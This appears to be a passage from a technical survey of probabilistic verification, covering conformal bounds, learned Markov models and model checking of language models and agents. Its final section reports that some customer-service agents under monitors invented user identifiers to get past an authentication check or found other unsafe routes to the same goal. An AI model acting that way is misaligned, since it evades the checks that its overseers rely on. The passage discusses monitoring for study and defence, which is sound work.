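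If the score is continuous and the bound is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ calibration scores, the share of future cases within the bound follows a Beta($k$, $n+1-k$) distribution over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and rank 95, the average share is exactly 95%, but about 44% of calibration sets give a share below 95%, and 2.5% give a share below 90%. A team that calibrates once and then deploys the system keeps the share that its own calibration set gave.

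To obtain a nested guarantee, the engineers take a higher rank. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a formula that replaces $\epsilon$ with

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and takes the score at rank $\lceil n(1-\bar\epsilon) \rceil$. With 1,000 runs and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, this is the 989th smallest score, compared with the 951st for average coverage. The formula is convenient but cautious, for the same reason as Hoeffding's inequality. The exact Beta distribution allows the 962nd. It also gives a finite bound from 59 runs, where the formula needs 600.

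Coverage is also averaged over the situations that the system meets, and a higher rank does not protect against this. If a car goes straight at a junction 95% of the time and turns left 5% of the time, a bound that always holds for going straight and never for turning left has 95% coverage. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* and address it by calibrating each kind of manoeuvre separately. This requires enough data on each kind. If one manoeuvre occurs in 1% of runs, it takes about 1,900 runs on average to collect the minimum of 19 examples for $\delta = 0.05$.

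### Verifying a small controller in place of a large one

Some networks choose the steering directly from the image without first estimating a position, so there is no position error to bound. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) verify such a controller indirectly, by training small networks to imitate its actions from the car's true position and speed instead of an image. The training also penalises small networks whose output changes sharply with their input, since these are harder to verify. A reachability tool called POLAR then computes all the states the system can reach under each small network.

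To transfer the result to the large network, Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the two, in one of two ways:

- **Trajectories.** Run both controllers from the same random starting state and record the largest distance between their states at any time. Expand the small controller's reachable sets by the resulting bound.
- **Actions.** Record the largest difference between the two controllers' actions during a run. Include the resulting bound as extra uncertainty in the small controller's action when computing the reachable sets.

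If the expanded set lies inside the goal region, the large controller reaches its goal with the chosen probability. If the set is too large, the engineers can divide the starting states into smaller groups and train a separate small network for each. The benchmarks were Mountain Car and two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a pole on a cart.

The method assumes that each state always produces the same image. This is reasonable for a simple simulation but not for a camera outdoors, where the light changes. Geng and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to this assumption by adding random noise to the state before generating the image.

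The action-based version records differences only in states that the small controller visits. Once the large controller acts differently, it may reach other states, where the difference could be greater than any in the calibration data. The trajectory-based version avoids this problem because it compares complete runs of both controllers.

### When the controller changes the data

The same difficulty affects any controller designed around a conformal bound. Engineers calibrate the network while one controller is driving, then use the bound to design a more cautious controller. The cautious controller keeps further from obstacles, so the camera records different images and the network's errors may be larger. The new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes this problem for controllers with a built-in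 mathematical safety condition, and calls the assumptions behind one-time guarantees "rather restrictive".

The problem is worse when other road users react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps out of a region around it. The size of the region determines how the car drives, which affects what the pedestrian does and therefore how large the region needs to be.

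The simplest way to preserve exchangeability is to keep the controller fixed. In their 2025 study of region-based bounds, Geng and colleagues collect data from runs of the same controller they later verify, so exchangeability holds as long as nothing else changes. If the verification fails and the designers adjust the controller, they need to collect new data from runs of the adjusted controller.

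A second option is to test the complete system from fresh starting points after the design is finished. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for controllers that switch to a safe backup when necessary. After $n$ runs with $k$ failures, it models the probability of a safe run with a Beta($n-k$, $k+1$) distribution. A lower quantile of this distribution is the lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval, so this final step amounts to statistical model checking.

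When complete runs are available, counting failures is simpler than reachability analysis and gives a stronger result for a single requirement and a fixed controller. If none of the 1,000 runs used to set the racing car's bounds hit a wall, the count would show with 95% confidence that the car crashes in at most 0.3% of runs. The conformal guarantee only limits the probability of leaving the reachable sets to 5%. The reachable sets have an advantage when engineers want to check many requirements, because the same 95% guarantee applies to all of them together. They also include combinations of errors that never occurred together in the data.

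Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a third reply, which lets the controller improve step by step:

1. Start with a region large enough to be safe, for example 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Drive with the resulting plan, record what pedestrians do, and compute a new conformal bound.
3. Add a margin for how much the pedestrian's path could change under the next plan.
4. Compute the next plan with the new bound and margin, and repeat.

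The margin is proportional to the change in the plan. For example, if a change of 1 unit in the car's controls can move the pedestrian by at most 3 metres, a change of 0.1 needs a margin of 0.3 metres. Each new plan therefore has a guarantee before the car follows it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give conditions under which the plans and bounds converge, and test the method in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

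In this example, the method depends on knowing the factor of 3. It assumes that a small change in the car's motion can cause only a small change in the pedestrian's. Real pedestrians often make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to cross in front of the car, and a slight change in the car's speed can change that decision. A later section covers conformal methods for environments that change for other reasons.

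### Sets that hold most of the probability

A set that contains 95% of runs can still be a poor description of where the system can go. If the wheels slip in one run in a hundred and the aircraft ends up far from the centreline, a conformal set can leave out this outcome and keep its 95% guarantee. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* how many samples it takes to find the full reachable set, including the unlikely parts.

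They measure accuracy by Hausdorff distance. Two sets are within distance $r$ of each other if every point of each set is within $r$ of some point of the other. The samples are the final states of runs from random starting points, and the analysis requires three conditions:

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes. Every point in it belongs to a ball of some minimum radius $r_0$ that fits inside the set.
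- Nearby states separate at a limited rate $L$, so after time $T$ the distance between them has grown by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$.
- No part of the starting set is too unlikely. The sampling density is everywhere at least a fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density.

Without such conditions, part of the reachable set could have so little probability that the samples would almost certainly miss it. With them, write $d$ for the number of state variables and $R$ for the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Then

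$$n \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{4e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{d}\left[\,d\ln\frac{8e^{LT}R}{r} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

samples are enough for every reachable state to be within $r$ of the estimated set, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the estimate includes all the sampled states. Whether the estimate also extends too far beyond the true set depends on how one constructs it from the samples.

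Liu and colleagues also prove that no cleverer estimate can avoid the exponential growth. For any method based on independent samples of final states, some system that meets the conditions defeats it with probability greater than $\delta$ if

$$n < \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{2r}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

For $LT = 1$, an accuracy of a tenth of $R$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this minimum is:

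| State variables | Samples needed in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 213 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
| 10 | 250 billion |

Longer runs are also expensive. With six state variables, raising $LT$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the minimum by about 400.

These figures are for the worst system that meets the conditions, and a particular system may be easier. Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. According to their fitted trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for the two-joint arm and 65 times as many for the four-joint arm. Choosing starting points adaptively to look for extreme outcomes reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to adaptive sampling, but more joints still made the task harder. The theory also requires each starting state to lead to a single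 final state, so it excludes systems whose control inputs are left open.

The number of runs conformal prediction needs does not depend on $d$, because the method only has to cover most of the probability. That coverage is enough for a requirement such as "at most 5% of runs leave the taxiway", but not for a claim that the aircraft can never reach a certain place. Combining the bound with reachability analysis helps to some extent, because the reachable sets then include every outcome of errors within the bound, even outcomes too rare to appear in any sample. If any error in a run exceeds the bound, the analysis does not limit where the aircraft may go.

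## Learning the whole model from recorded behaviour

The methods so far need a person to write down part of the model, such as its states, the rules of a game or an equation of motion. In model learning, an algorithm infers the whole model from recorded runs, called traces, and a model checker analyses the result. This suits systems that nobody can describe precisely, such as old software without documentation. A later section covers models learned from the traces of AI agents. Engineers who have traces could also just count how many meet the requirement, so a learned model is useful only if it provides something that counting does not.

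### Merging states with similar futures

A trace records what a system did but not which state it was in. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), Mao, Chen and colleagues infer the states by merging points in the traces after which the system behaves the same way.

Suppose engineers have logs of 10,000 ten-step taxi runs that record only C (centred), D (drifting) or O (off the taxiway). Unknown to them, the first drift damages a tyre, and from then on a centred aircraft drifts with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.1. The algorithm works as follows:

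1. Arrange the traces in a tree. All 10,000 runs start at C. The next entry is C in 9,000 runs and D in 1,000, and 900 of those 1,000 then return to C.
2. Pick two nodes with the same latest observation, and compare how often each possible observation comes next.
3. If the shares are close enough, and the same is true of all later pairs of nodes, merge the two.
4. When no more nodes can merge, turn the counts into transition probabilities.

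If an observation follows $k_1$ of $n_1$ visits to one node and $k_2$ of $n_2$ visits to the other, the shares are close enough when

$$\left|\frac{k_1}{n_1}-\frac{k_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the error allowance for a single comparison. After C-C, 900 of 9,000 aircraft drift, the same share as at the start, so those nodes merge. After C-D-C, 270 of 900 drift. The difference from the start is 0.2 and the limit for $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.059, so the algorithm keeps two separate centred states and has in effect discovered the damaged tyre.

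With only 500 runs in the same proportions, the limit is 0.263 and the algorithm merges the two states. It merges states unless there is enough evidence that they differ, so a shortage of data produces a simpler model, and nothing in the model shows that this has happened.

If the system takes inputs, the algorithm compares nodes separately for each input, and the result is an MDP. Mao and colleagues tested this on a simulated slot machine where the player chooses which of three reels to spin. For the largest version, the algorithm recovered the correct number of states, 1,727, from two million recorded symbols.

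The method assumes that the input and the resulting observation together determine the next state. To break this assumption, Mao and colleagues gave the middle reel two kinds of bar that look identical but affect the other reels differently. With bars on the first two reels, the highest true probability of completing three bars on the next spin was 0.30, but the learned models gave 0.03 to 0.07. The models do not distinguish the two kinds of bar, so their estimates average over both, and the favourable kind is rare. If the player spins the first reel first, the average is 0.075. The models had almost the same number of states as those learned for the ordinary machine, so their size did not reveal the problem. Many of their other predictions, including the largest expected prize, were still good.

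Mao and colleagues show that when the assumptions hold and the data grow without limit, the learned structure becomes correct, and the highest and lowest probabilities of any LTL requirement approach their true values. Verdicts on PCTL formulas may not converge, because these formulas contain thresholds. If the threshold and the true probability are both exactly 0.1, estimates may keep falling on either side of 0.1, changing the verdict each time they cross it. The convergence result also gives no error bound for any particular number of traces.

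### Learning by queries

Passive learning, as in the method above, uses whatever traces it is given, while active learning chooses which inputs to try next. The best-known active learning algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for automata without probabilities. L\* uses membership queries, which ask how the system responds to one sequence of inputs, and equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed model is correct and, if it is not, request a sequence on which it fails.

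L\* might be used to learn a model of a lamp with one button. Membership queries show that the lamp is off after no presses, on after one and off after two. Two presses seem to lead back to the start, so L\* proposes a model with two states. If the lamp burns out at the hundredth press, the equivalence query should return a sequence of 101 presses, after which the model wrongly predicts that the lamp is on. But with a real lamp, testing is the only way to answer an equivalence query, and a tester who stops at fifty presses will accept the wrong model. Testing can guarantee that the model is correct only if the tester knows an upper limit on the lamp's number of states.

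Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, extend the algorithm to MDPs by recording how likely each output is. Their small example is a faulty coffee machine:

| Observed so far | Next: press button | Next: insert coin |
|---|---|---|
| start | start (1) | beep (1) |
| start, coin, beep | coffee (0.8), start (0.2) | beep (1) |
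| start, coin, beep, button, coffee | start (1) | beep (1) |

Each row becomes a state. The first and third rows have the same entries but end in different outputs, so they remain separate states. Pressing the button at the start gives the output "start" and a row identical to the first, so in the model this action leads back to the same state.

In practice the learner estimates these probabilities from repeated tests, and it compares rows with the same statistical test that Mao and colleagues use. If it has tried an action too few times, it sends that transition to an artificial state called "chaos" and samples the sequence again. It usually stops when nearly every row matches exactly one state. Like the passive method, it is proven to converge but has no error bound for a finite sample.

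Tappler and colleagues compared the two methods on known models, giving each about the same amount of data. The table shows some of the highest probabilities that a model checker computed:

| Requirement | True model | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches goal within 11 steps (35 states) | 0.9622 | 0.9651 | 0.2306 |
| Robot reaches goal within 14 steps (72 states) | 0.9348 | 0.9404 | 0.0208 |
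| Two processes finish with heads and tails (272 states) | 0.1069 | 0 | 0 |

The passive learner's traces came from random inputs, and a robot that moves at random seldom gets far. The first two rows therefore show the value of choosing inputs well, but not how the passive algorithm would do with better traces. The last row is more worrying for safety, because the two processes are supposed to agree and the learned models give zero probability to a disagreement that can happen more than 10% of the time. The active learner had found only 163 of the 272 states, because a short test is very unlikely to reach many of the others.

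### One requirement or every requirement

An error bound for a learned model can cover one chosen requirement or every requirement that a logic can express. The broader kind has the form

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\,|p_{\text{model}}(\varphi)-p_{\text{system}}(\varphi)|\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } \varphi\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Because the probability guarantee covers every $\varphi$ simultaneously, engineers can choose requirements after seeing the model and check as many as they like without dividing $\delta$ among them.

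A learned model can have a small error in every transition probability and still be badly wrong about the probability of eventually reaching a given state. Suppose that at each step a taxiing aircraft leaves the taxiway with probability 0.0001, reaches the gate with probability 0.0003 and otherwise keeps taxiing. The probability that it eventually leaves the taxiway is 0.25. A learned model with the two numbers swapped is wrong by only 0.0002 on each transition, but it puts this probability at 0.75. The average run lasts 2,500 steps, which is long enough for small errors to add up. If no recorded trace includes an aircraft leaving the taxiway, the learned model puts the probability at 0.

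*Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) provides a bound that covers all requirements in computation tree logic (CTL). The method uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the count of each transition so that those missing from the traces don't get probability zero. The engineers need to know which transitions are possible, because smoothing an impossible one would give it a positive probability. For a single requirement about the time to failure, the observed frequencies are enough without smoothing.

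Bazille and colleagues also show that no learning method can give such a bound for all of LTL. For example, two coins might land heads with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501. A very long LTL formula can list every series of ten million tosses with more than 50.05% heads. The second coin almost always satisfies this formula, and the first almost never does. However small the error in a learned probability, a long enough formula can magnify it in this way.

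The amount of data needed also depends on how the system moves between its states. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, study learning from one long trace. The necessary length depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on its spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Learning a system that switches between two modes once a month takes many months of logs, however many readings it records per second.

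### Safe input sequences with a PAC guarantee

Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, learn only the part of a model that matters for safety. A Mealy machine is an automaton whose output depends on its present state and latest input. They assume that the system behaves like a deterministic Mealy machine, that an observer can tell whether a run was safe, and that all input sequences are equally likely. The procedure is:

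1. Draw random input sequences of length $k$ until $n$ of them have been safe.
2. For each safe sequence not yet covered, test at every step whether all other inputs would also have been safe. If so, mark that step as irrelevant. The sequence becomes a pattern that may cover many others.
3. Count the sequences that the patterns cover, and divide by the number of all possible sequences.

The guarantee comes from Leslie Valiant's original theory of PAC learning. If $x$ is the number of safe sequences and

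$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta}\left(x+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the patterns cover no unsafe sequence and miss a random safe one with probability at most $\delta$.

The test case was a car whose driver steers left, right or straight at each step, with a lane-keeping system that returns the car to the centre after it leaves the lane. With $n = 1{,}000$, the results were:

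| Steps | Safe sequences found | Confidence | Learned safety probability | Share of 1,000 random runs that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 207 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 988 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Following the car through its four states shows that 50,623 of the 59,049 possible ten-step sequences, or 86%, are safe. The learner found only 988 of these, though its confidence of about zero correctly signals that the result is unreliable. Direct counting on 1,000 runs gave an estimate close to the true 86%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 89%.

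Plambeck and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly. They name its PAC confidence as an advantage over other statistical methods, but a Clopper-Pearson interval also gives a confidence level. The sample size is hard to justify for this example, since the formula requires about two million safe sequences for 95% confidence at ten steps. Because the machine is deterministic, trying each of the 59,049 possible sequences once would give the exact answer.

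### Comparing learned models with direct estimation

The most direct test of whether learning is worthwhile is in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016). They compared a merging algorithm similar to the one above, their own genetic algorithm that searches for the best way to merge, and PRISM's statistical model checking. They ran all three on six standard PRISM benchmarks and some randomly generated Markov chains, gave each the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and measured the relative error against the exact probability.

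Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate. The genetic algorithm usually did better than the standard one, and both worked well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states. On larger systems, the results could be far off. In some cases the error rose and fell as data were added, so a user could not tell which result to trust. One reason may be that the standard algorithm searches for the $\delta$ with the best score. The search assumes that the score has a single peak, but Wang and colleagues found that the score often fluctuates.

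Three benchmarks caused particular trouble:

- In a file-transfer protocol, the failures were so rare that no trace contained one, and the learned models gave a probability of 0. Direct sampling is ineffective here too.
- In a leader-election protocol, the true probability of electing a leader jumps as the number of rounds increases. The learned models smoothed out the jump and were badly wrong for three to five rounds, while direct estimates were consistent with the true values.
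- A contract-signing protocol had dozens of integer variables, and learning would have taken days. It took seconds after the researchers simplified the traces, but they had no general method for choosing the simplification.

Given equal time, statistical model checking can collect more runs than learning, because learning uses part of its time for computation. If each run takes an hour on real equipment, that computation time hardly matters, and the experiment does not show which approach is better when both use the same traces.

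### What the assumptions add

For some requirements, the two approaches give the same answer from the same traces. Suppose each of 1,000 recorded runs continues until the aircraft reaches the gate or leaves the taxiway, and it leaves the taxiway in 80 of them. A Markov chain built from the plain transition counts gives a probability of exactly 0.08 for eventually leaving, no matter which intermediate states the learner merged. This is because the expected number of visits to each state in the chain equals the average number in the data.

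The approaches differ when the model combines pieces of different runs. For example, 500 ten-step taxi runs with a constant drift rate of 0.1 can be used to estimate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within two steps, which is actually 0.010. Direct counting uses only the first two steps of each run and has a typical error of 0.0044. A three-state chain uses every step and has a typical error of 0.0016. Counting would need about eight times as many runs to match it.

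The gain depends entirely on the assumption that the aircraft's past makes no difference. If the first drift damages a tyre, as in the earlier example, 500 runs are too few for the merging algorithm to detect the effect. It pools all the centred steps and estimates a drift rate of about 0.147, which gives an answer of 0.0147. More runs do not correct this error while the states remain merged. The direct count still approaches 0.010 as runs are added, because it requires only that the runs are independent and come from the right distribution.

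Even so, a learned model is the only option for some systems. Wang and colleagues could not restart a water-treatment testbed thousands of times, so they learned models from a single long recording. On data from another day, the models gave the readings of three sensors an average probability of at least 0.97 per step. A high average is easy to reach here, because the readings change slowly and predicting no change is usually right. It is also weak evidence about the rare excursions that a safety requirement concerns.

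A model can also answer new questions without new runs, including some with no time limit, and it can suggest why a requirement holds. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) presents a related method that uses a learned model without assuming it is correct. The method reduces the traces to a few yes-or-no facts, learns a Markov chain from them and runs a model checker on the chain. If the chain violates the requirement, the method tests the counterexample statistically against the real system. If the counterexample is false, the method adds another fact to the traces and learns a new chain. If the chain meets the requirement, the method concludes that the system is safe if the model is correct, which someone still has to prove.

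## Checking language models and AI agents

Algorithms that learn a model from traces have to infer its states and estimate its probabilities, but a language model provides both directly. It generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. If we treat the whole text so far as the state, this process is a Markov chain with known transition probabilities.

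A language model's score for the next token can serve as a transition probability, unlike an object detector's score, because the software uses it to draw the token. The score can be used to predict what the model will write, but not whether the text is true. Since the probabilities don't have to be estimated from data, the results for a given prompt need no confidence level.

### Cutting the chain down

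The difficulty is the size of the chain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>45</sup> possible texts of ten tokens. Most of them are extremely unlikely, so researchers explore only the likeliest continuations of a given prompt:

1. Take the prompt as the initial state and compute the distribution over the next token.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens, for example until they add up to 90% of the probability, and create a state for each.
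3. Send the remaining probability to an end state called "unexplored".
4. Repeat this for every new state until the text ends or reaches a maximum length.
5. Run a program on the text of each state to label it, for example as containing a forbidden phrase.
6. Use a model checker to compute the probability of reaching a labelled state.

Keeping three tokens per step for ten steps gives 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 paths and takes 29,524 runs of the network. If the three tokens have 95% of the probability at every step, the paths together have $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the total probability. The other 40% is unexplored, and any of it might lead to a failure. If the checker finds failing paths with a total probability of 0.01, the true failure probability can be anywhere from 0.01 to about 0.41.

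Longer texts need a much larger share at each step. The table shows how much probability remains unexplored:

| Length in tokens | Keeping 95% per step | Keeping 99% | Keeping 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

Simulating whole runs often gives a narrower range for less work. Sampling 1,000 texts of ten tokens takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, and if ten of the texts fail, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.005 to 0.018. Exploring the tree works better when the model is nearly certain of each token, because a few paths then cover almost all the probability. It can also find a specific bad output that a sample of ordinary size would probably miss.

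### Five tokens after a prompt

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied this method to several open models with up to 7 billion parameters. They first measured how concentrated the distributions are, using 153 prompts from a public collection. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average. Llama 2's probability was spread more widely.

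One test measured how likely male or female terms were to predominate at some point in the five tokens after "The player won because". At each step, the method kept tokens until their combined probability reached 80%, with a maximum of 15 tokens. For Mistral-7B, the probability was 0.0365 for male terms and 0.0030 for female terms. The chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

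Gross and colleagues conclude that this model and three others favour male terms. The figures are exact for the restricted process, in which the model can use only the tokens that were kept, but they are much weaker evidence about the model itself. If each step kept exactly 80% of the probability, about 67% would be unexplored after five steps, far more than the difference between 0.0365 and 0.0030. A sample of a few thousand continuations would be more convincing evidence of whether the model favours male terms.

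The copyright test gave a more useful result. Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of continuing the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita* with text very close to the original, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. The unexplored probability can only raise these figures, so it does not weaken the conclusion. The chains had fewer than 2,000 states and took about two minutes.

These results don't extend to other prompts. Gross and colleagues chose four short openings to provoke problems, not to represent what users type. When they replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock", the probability of male terms changed considerably. A program that counts gendered words or scores sentiment may also mislabel a text, and the model checker treats every label as correct.

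### From one prompt to a population of inputs

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, include the unexplored probability in the result. Suppose a requirement applies to complete texts, and $p$ is the true probability that the model satisfies it. If $q$ is the probability that the checker finds in the tree, and $r$ is the probability lost by cutting unlikely tokens or stopping at the maximum length, then

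$$q \le p \le q + r.$$

The lower bound holds because every path in the tree is a real path with its actual probability. The upper bound covers the case where all the lost text would have satisfied the requirement. By the same formula, a failure that appears nowhere in the tree can still have a probability of up to $r$.

The main example is a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The input describes the part by six features, such as its geometry and tolerance, and the output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. There are only 7,840 possible parts and 53 tokens. Each sequence must start with one shape-giving operation, followed by any refining operations and then any finishing ones.

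For each part in the test set, Spieker and colleagues checked whether the lower bound on a correctly ordered plan was at least 0.9. They repeated this for versions of the model trained on different shares of the data:

| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy | Average probability lost | Parts with a lower bound of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.093 | 57.6% |
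| 20% | 100% | 0.079 | 70.5% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.032 | 100% |

Test accuracy measures only the plan that the model produces by always choosing the most likely token, so it cannot distinguish the last four versions, which differ in how much probability they assign to other plans. That difference matters if the software samples tokens at random.

The 25.2% in the last column is the share of parts that the method could certify. It could not certify the rest because it lost too much probability in the branches it cut, but the trees for all five versions contained no misordered plans. When Spieker and colleagues explored the most important cut branches for 50 parts, the median probability lost for the 10% version fell from 0.163 to 0.120. With more computation, the method would therefore certify more parts without any change to the model.

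The tree for a version trained on 1% of the data did contain misordered plans. A shortest-path algorithm found the most likely one, which starts with a finishing operation and has probability 0.0035. An engineer can inspect such a plan directly. At a lower temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, ten random plans from this version almost always included a correctly ordered one. But they included the fully correct plan for only 56% of parts, because a plan can follow the ordering rule and still be wrong for the part.

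The share of certified parts also counts every part equally, while a factory may order a few kinds far more often than others. With only 7,840 possible inputs, engineers can check them all and weight each by how often it occurs. They can't do this for a chatbot, because its users can type anything. Instead, they would have to sample real prompts, check each one, and put a confidence interval around the share that meet the requirement. This reintroduces $\delta$, along with the assumption that future prompts will resemble the sample.

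A second example shows how quickly the method gets harder. The model has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and it writes molecules as strings of characters. Even with a maximum length of 20 tokens, the average chain had 13,150 states and took almost nine minutes per prompt. For 110 of 200 prompts, the tree contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the average probability was 0.248 for a complete string and 0.084 for a valid molecule, so about two thirds of the completed strings were invalid. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the 200 prompts do not represent any real use, and they give no population guarantee for this model.

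### Language models that choose actions

A language model can also act as a policy for an MDP, like the small networks that drove the car in Racetrack. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to the model in words and ask for one action. A program reads the action from the reply, and the tool adds only the states this action can lead to. The result is a Markov chain that Storm can check exactly if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. They ensured this by fixing the random seed.

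In the game Frozen Lake, a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one without falling into a hole. The player moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. The probabilities of falling into the water were:

| Policy | Probability of falling in | States reached |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 0.98 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.97 | 17 |
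| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.96 | 17 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0 | 4 |
| Network trained on the game | 0.18 | 14 |

Mistral met the requirement to avoid the water only because it never tried to cross. It reached just four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. Since it also had no chance of falling in, it must have always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top edge for ever. Engineers should therefore also require a minimum probability of reaching the goal.

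In a second game, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel. With three of the five language models, the taxi was certain to run out. With DeepSeek-R1 it never did, but two of the model's replies contained no valid action, so the tool may have substituted a default one. The verified policy includes the prompt, the program that reads the reply and any default action, so changing any of these requires a new check.

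All of these models were small enough to run on one ordinary machine, so the results are only weak evidence of what larger models can do. Checking larger models would also take more computation. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and checking it on the 17 states of Frozen Lake took more than four hours. The fixed seed is another limitation, since a different seed could produce different answers and therefore a different policy. Gross and colleagues could have represented random choices in the Markov chain if their software had given them access to the token probabilities.

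The biggest simplification is that the model receives each state in a fresh prompt, without a record of its earlier moves. An AI agent usually keeps a record of its instructions, actions and results, and this record influences what it does next. To model such an agent, each state would have to include the whole record, and the chain would again be as large as the set of possible texts.

### Warnings from earlier runs

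Another approach is to model an agent as a Markov chain whose states record a few facts that matter for safety and whose transition probabilities are estimated from the agent's past runs. *ProbGuard* (2025) presents a monitor that learns such a chain. During operation, it finds the agent's current state in the chain, predicts whether a violation is likely, and can intervene before one happens.

Suppose a household robot's log contains 200 visits to the state "metal in the microwave, door closed", and the robot switched the microwave on next in 30 of them, so the estimated risk is 0.15. A monitor with a limit of 0.1 would intervene as soon as the robot closed the door. If the log had 3 such cases in 20 visits, the estimate would be the same, but the 95% interval would widen from 0.10–0.21 to 0.03–0.38.

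*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household agents. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. These results are promising, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, and 15.84 seconds was the maximum warning time. The ProbGuard study was the only one of the 38 to use a probabilistic model, so there is little to compare it with.

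The warnings come with PAC-style guarantees, but these account only for the limited number of runs, not for facts missing from the states. For example, the robot is much more likely to switch the microwave on if the user has asked it to heat a foil tray, but the state does not include the user's request. The learned chain therefore averages over all requests, just as the taxiing model that was learned from too few runs averaged over good and damaged tyres.

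Intervening also changes the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned from runs without a monitor does not show what the agent does after a monitor blocks it. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check, and others found a different unsafe route to the same goal.

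One remedy is to collect new runs with the monitor switched on and learn the chain again. AgentGuard, another tool in the survey, learns an MDP and checks it with probabilistic model checking while the agent is operating. Because such a tool analyzes its data repeatedly, it needs confidence sequences or a similar correction.

### Uncertain facts that may be connected

Monitors for agents that use tools often enforce a strict rule, such as "never send a file with personal data to an outsider". Even when the rule is clear, it may be uncertain whether a given file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest probability of a violation consistent with the information available to the monitor.

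In their example, an agent removes personal data from file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to another company. A detector puts the probability of personal data at 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. There is a leak if A contains personal data and the redaction fails, or if B contains personal data. If all three events are independent, the probability of a leak is

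$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.272.$$

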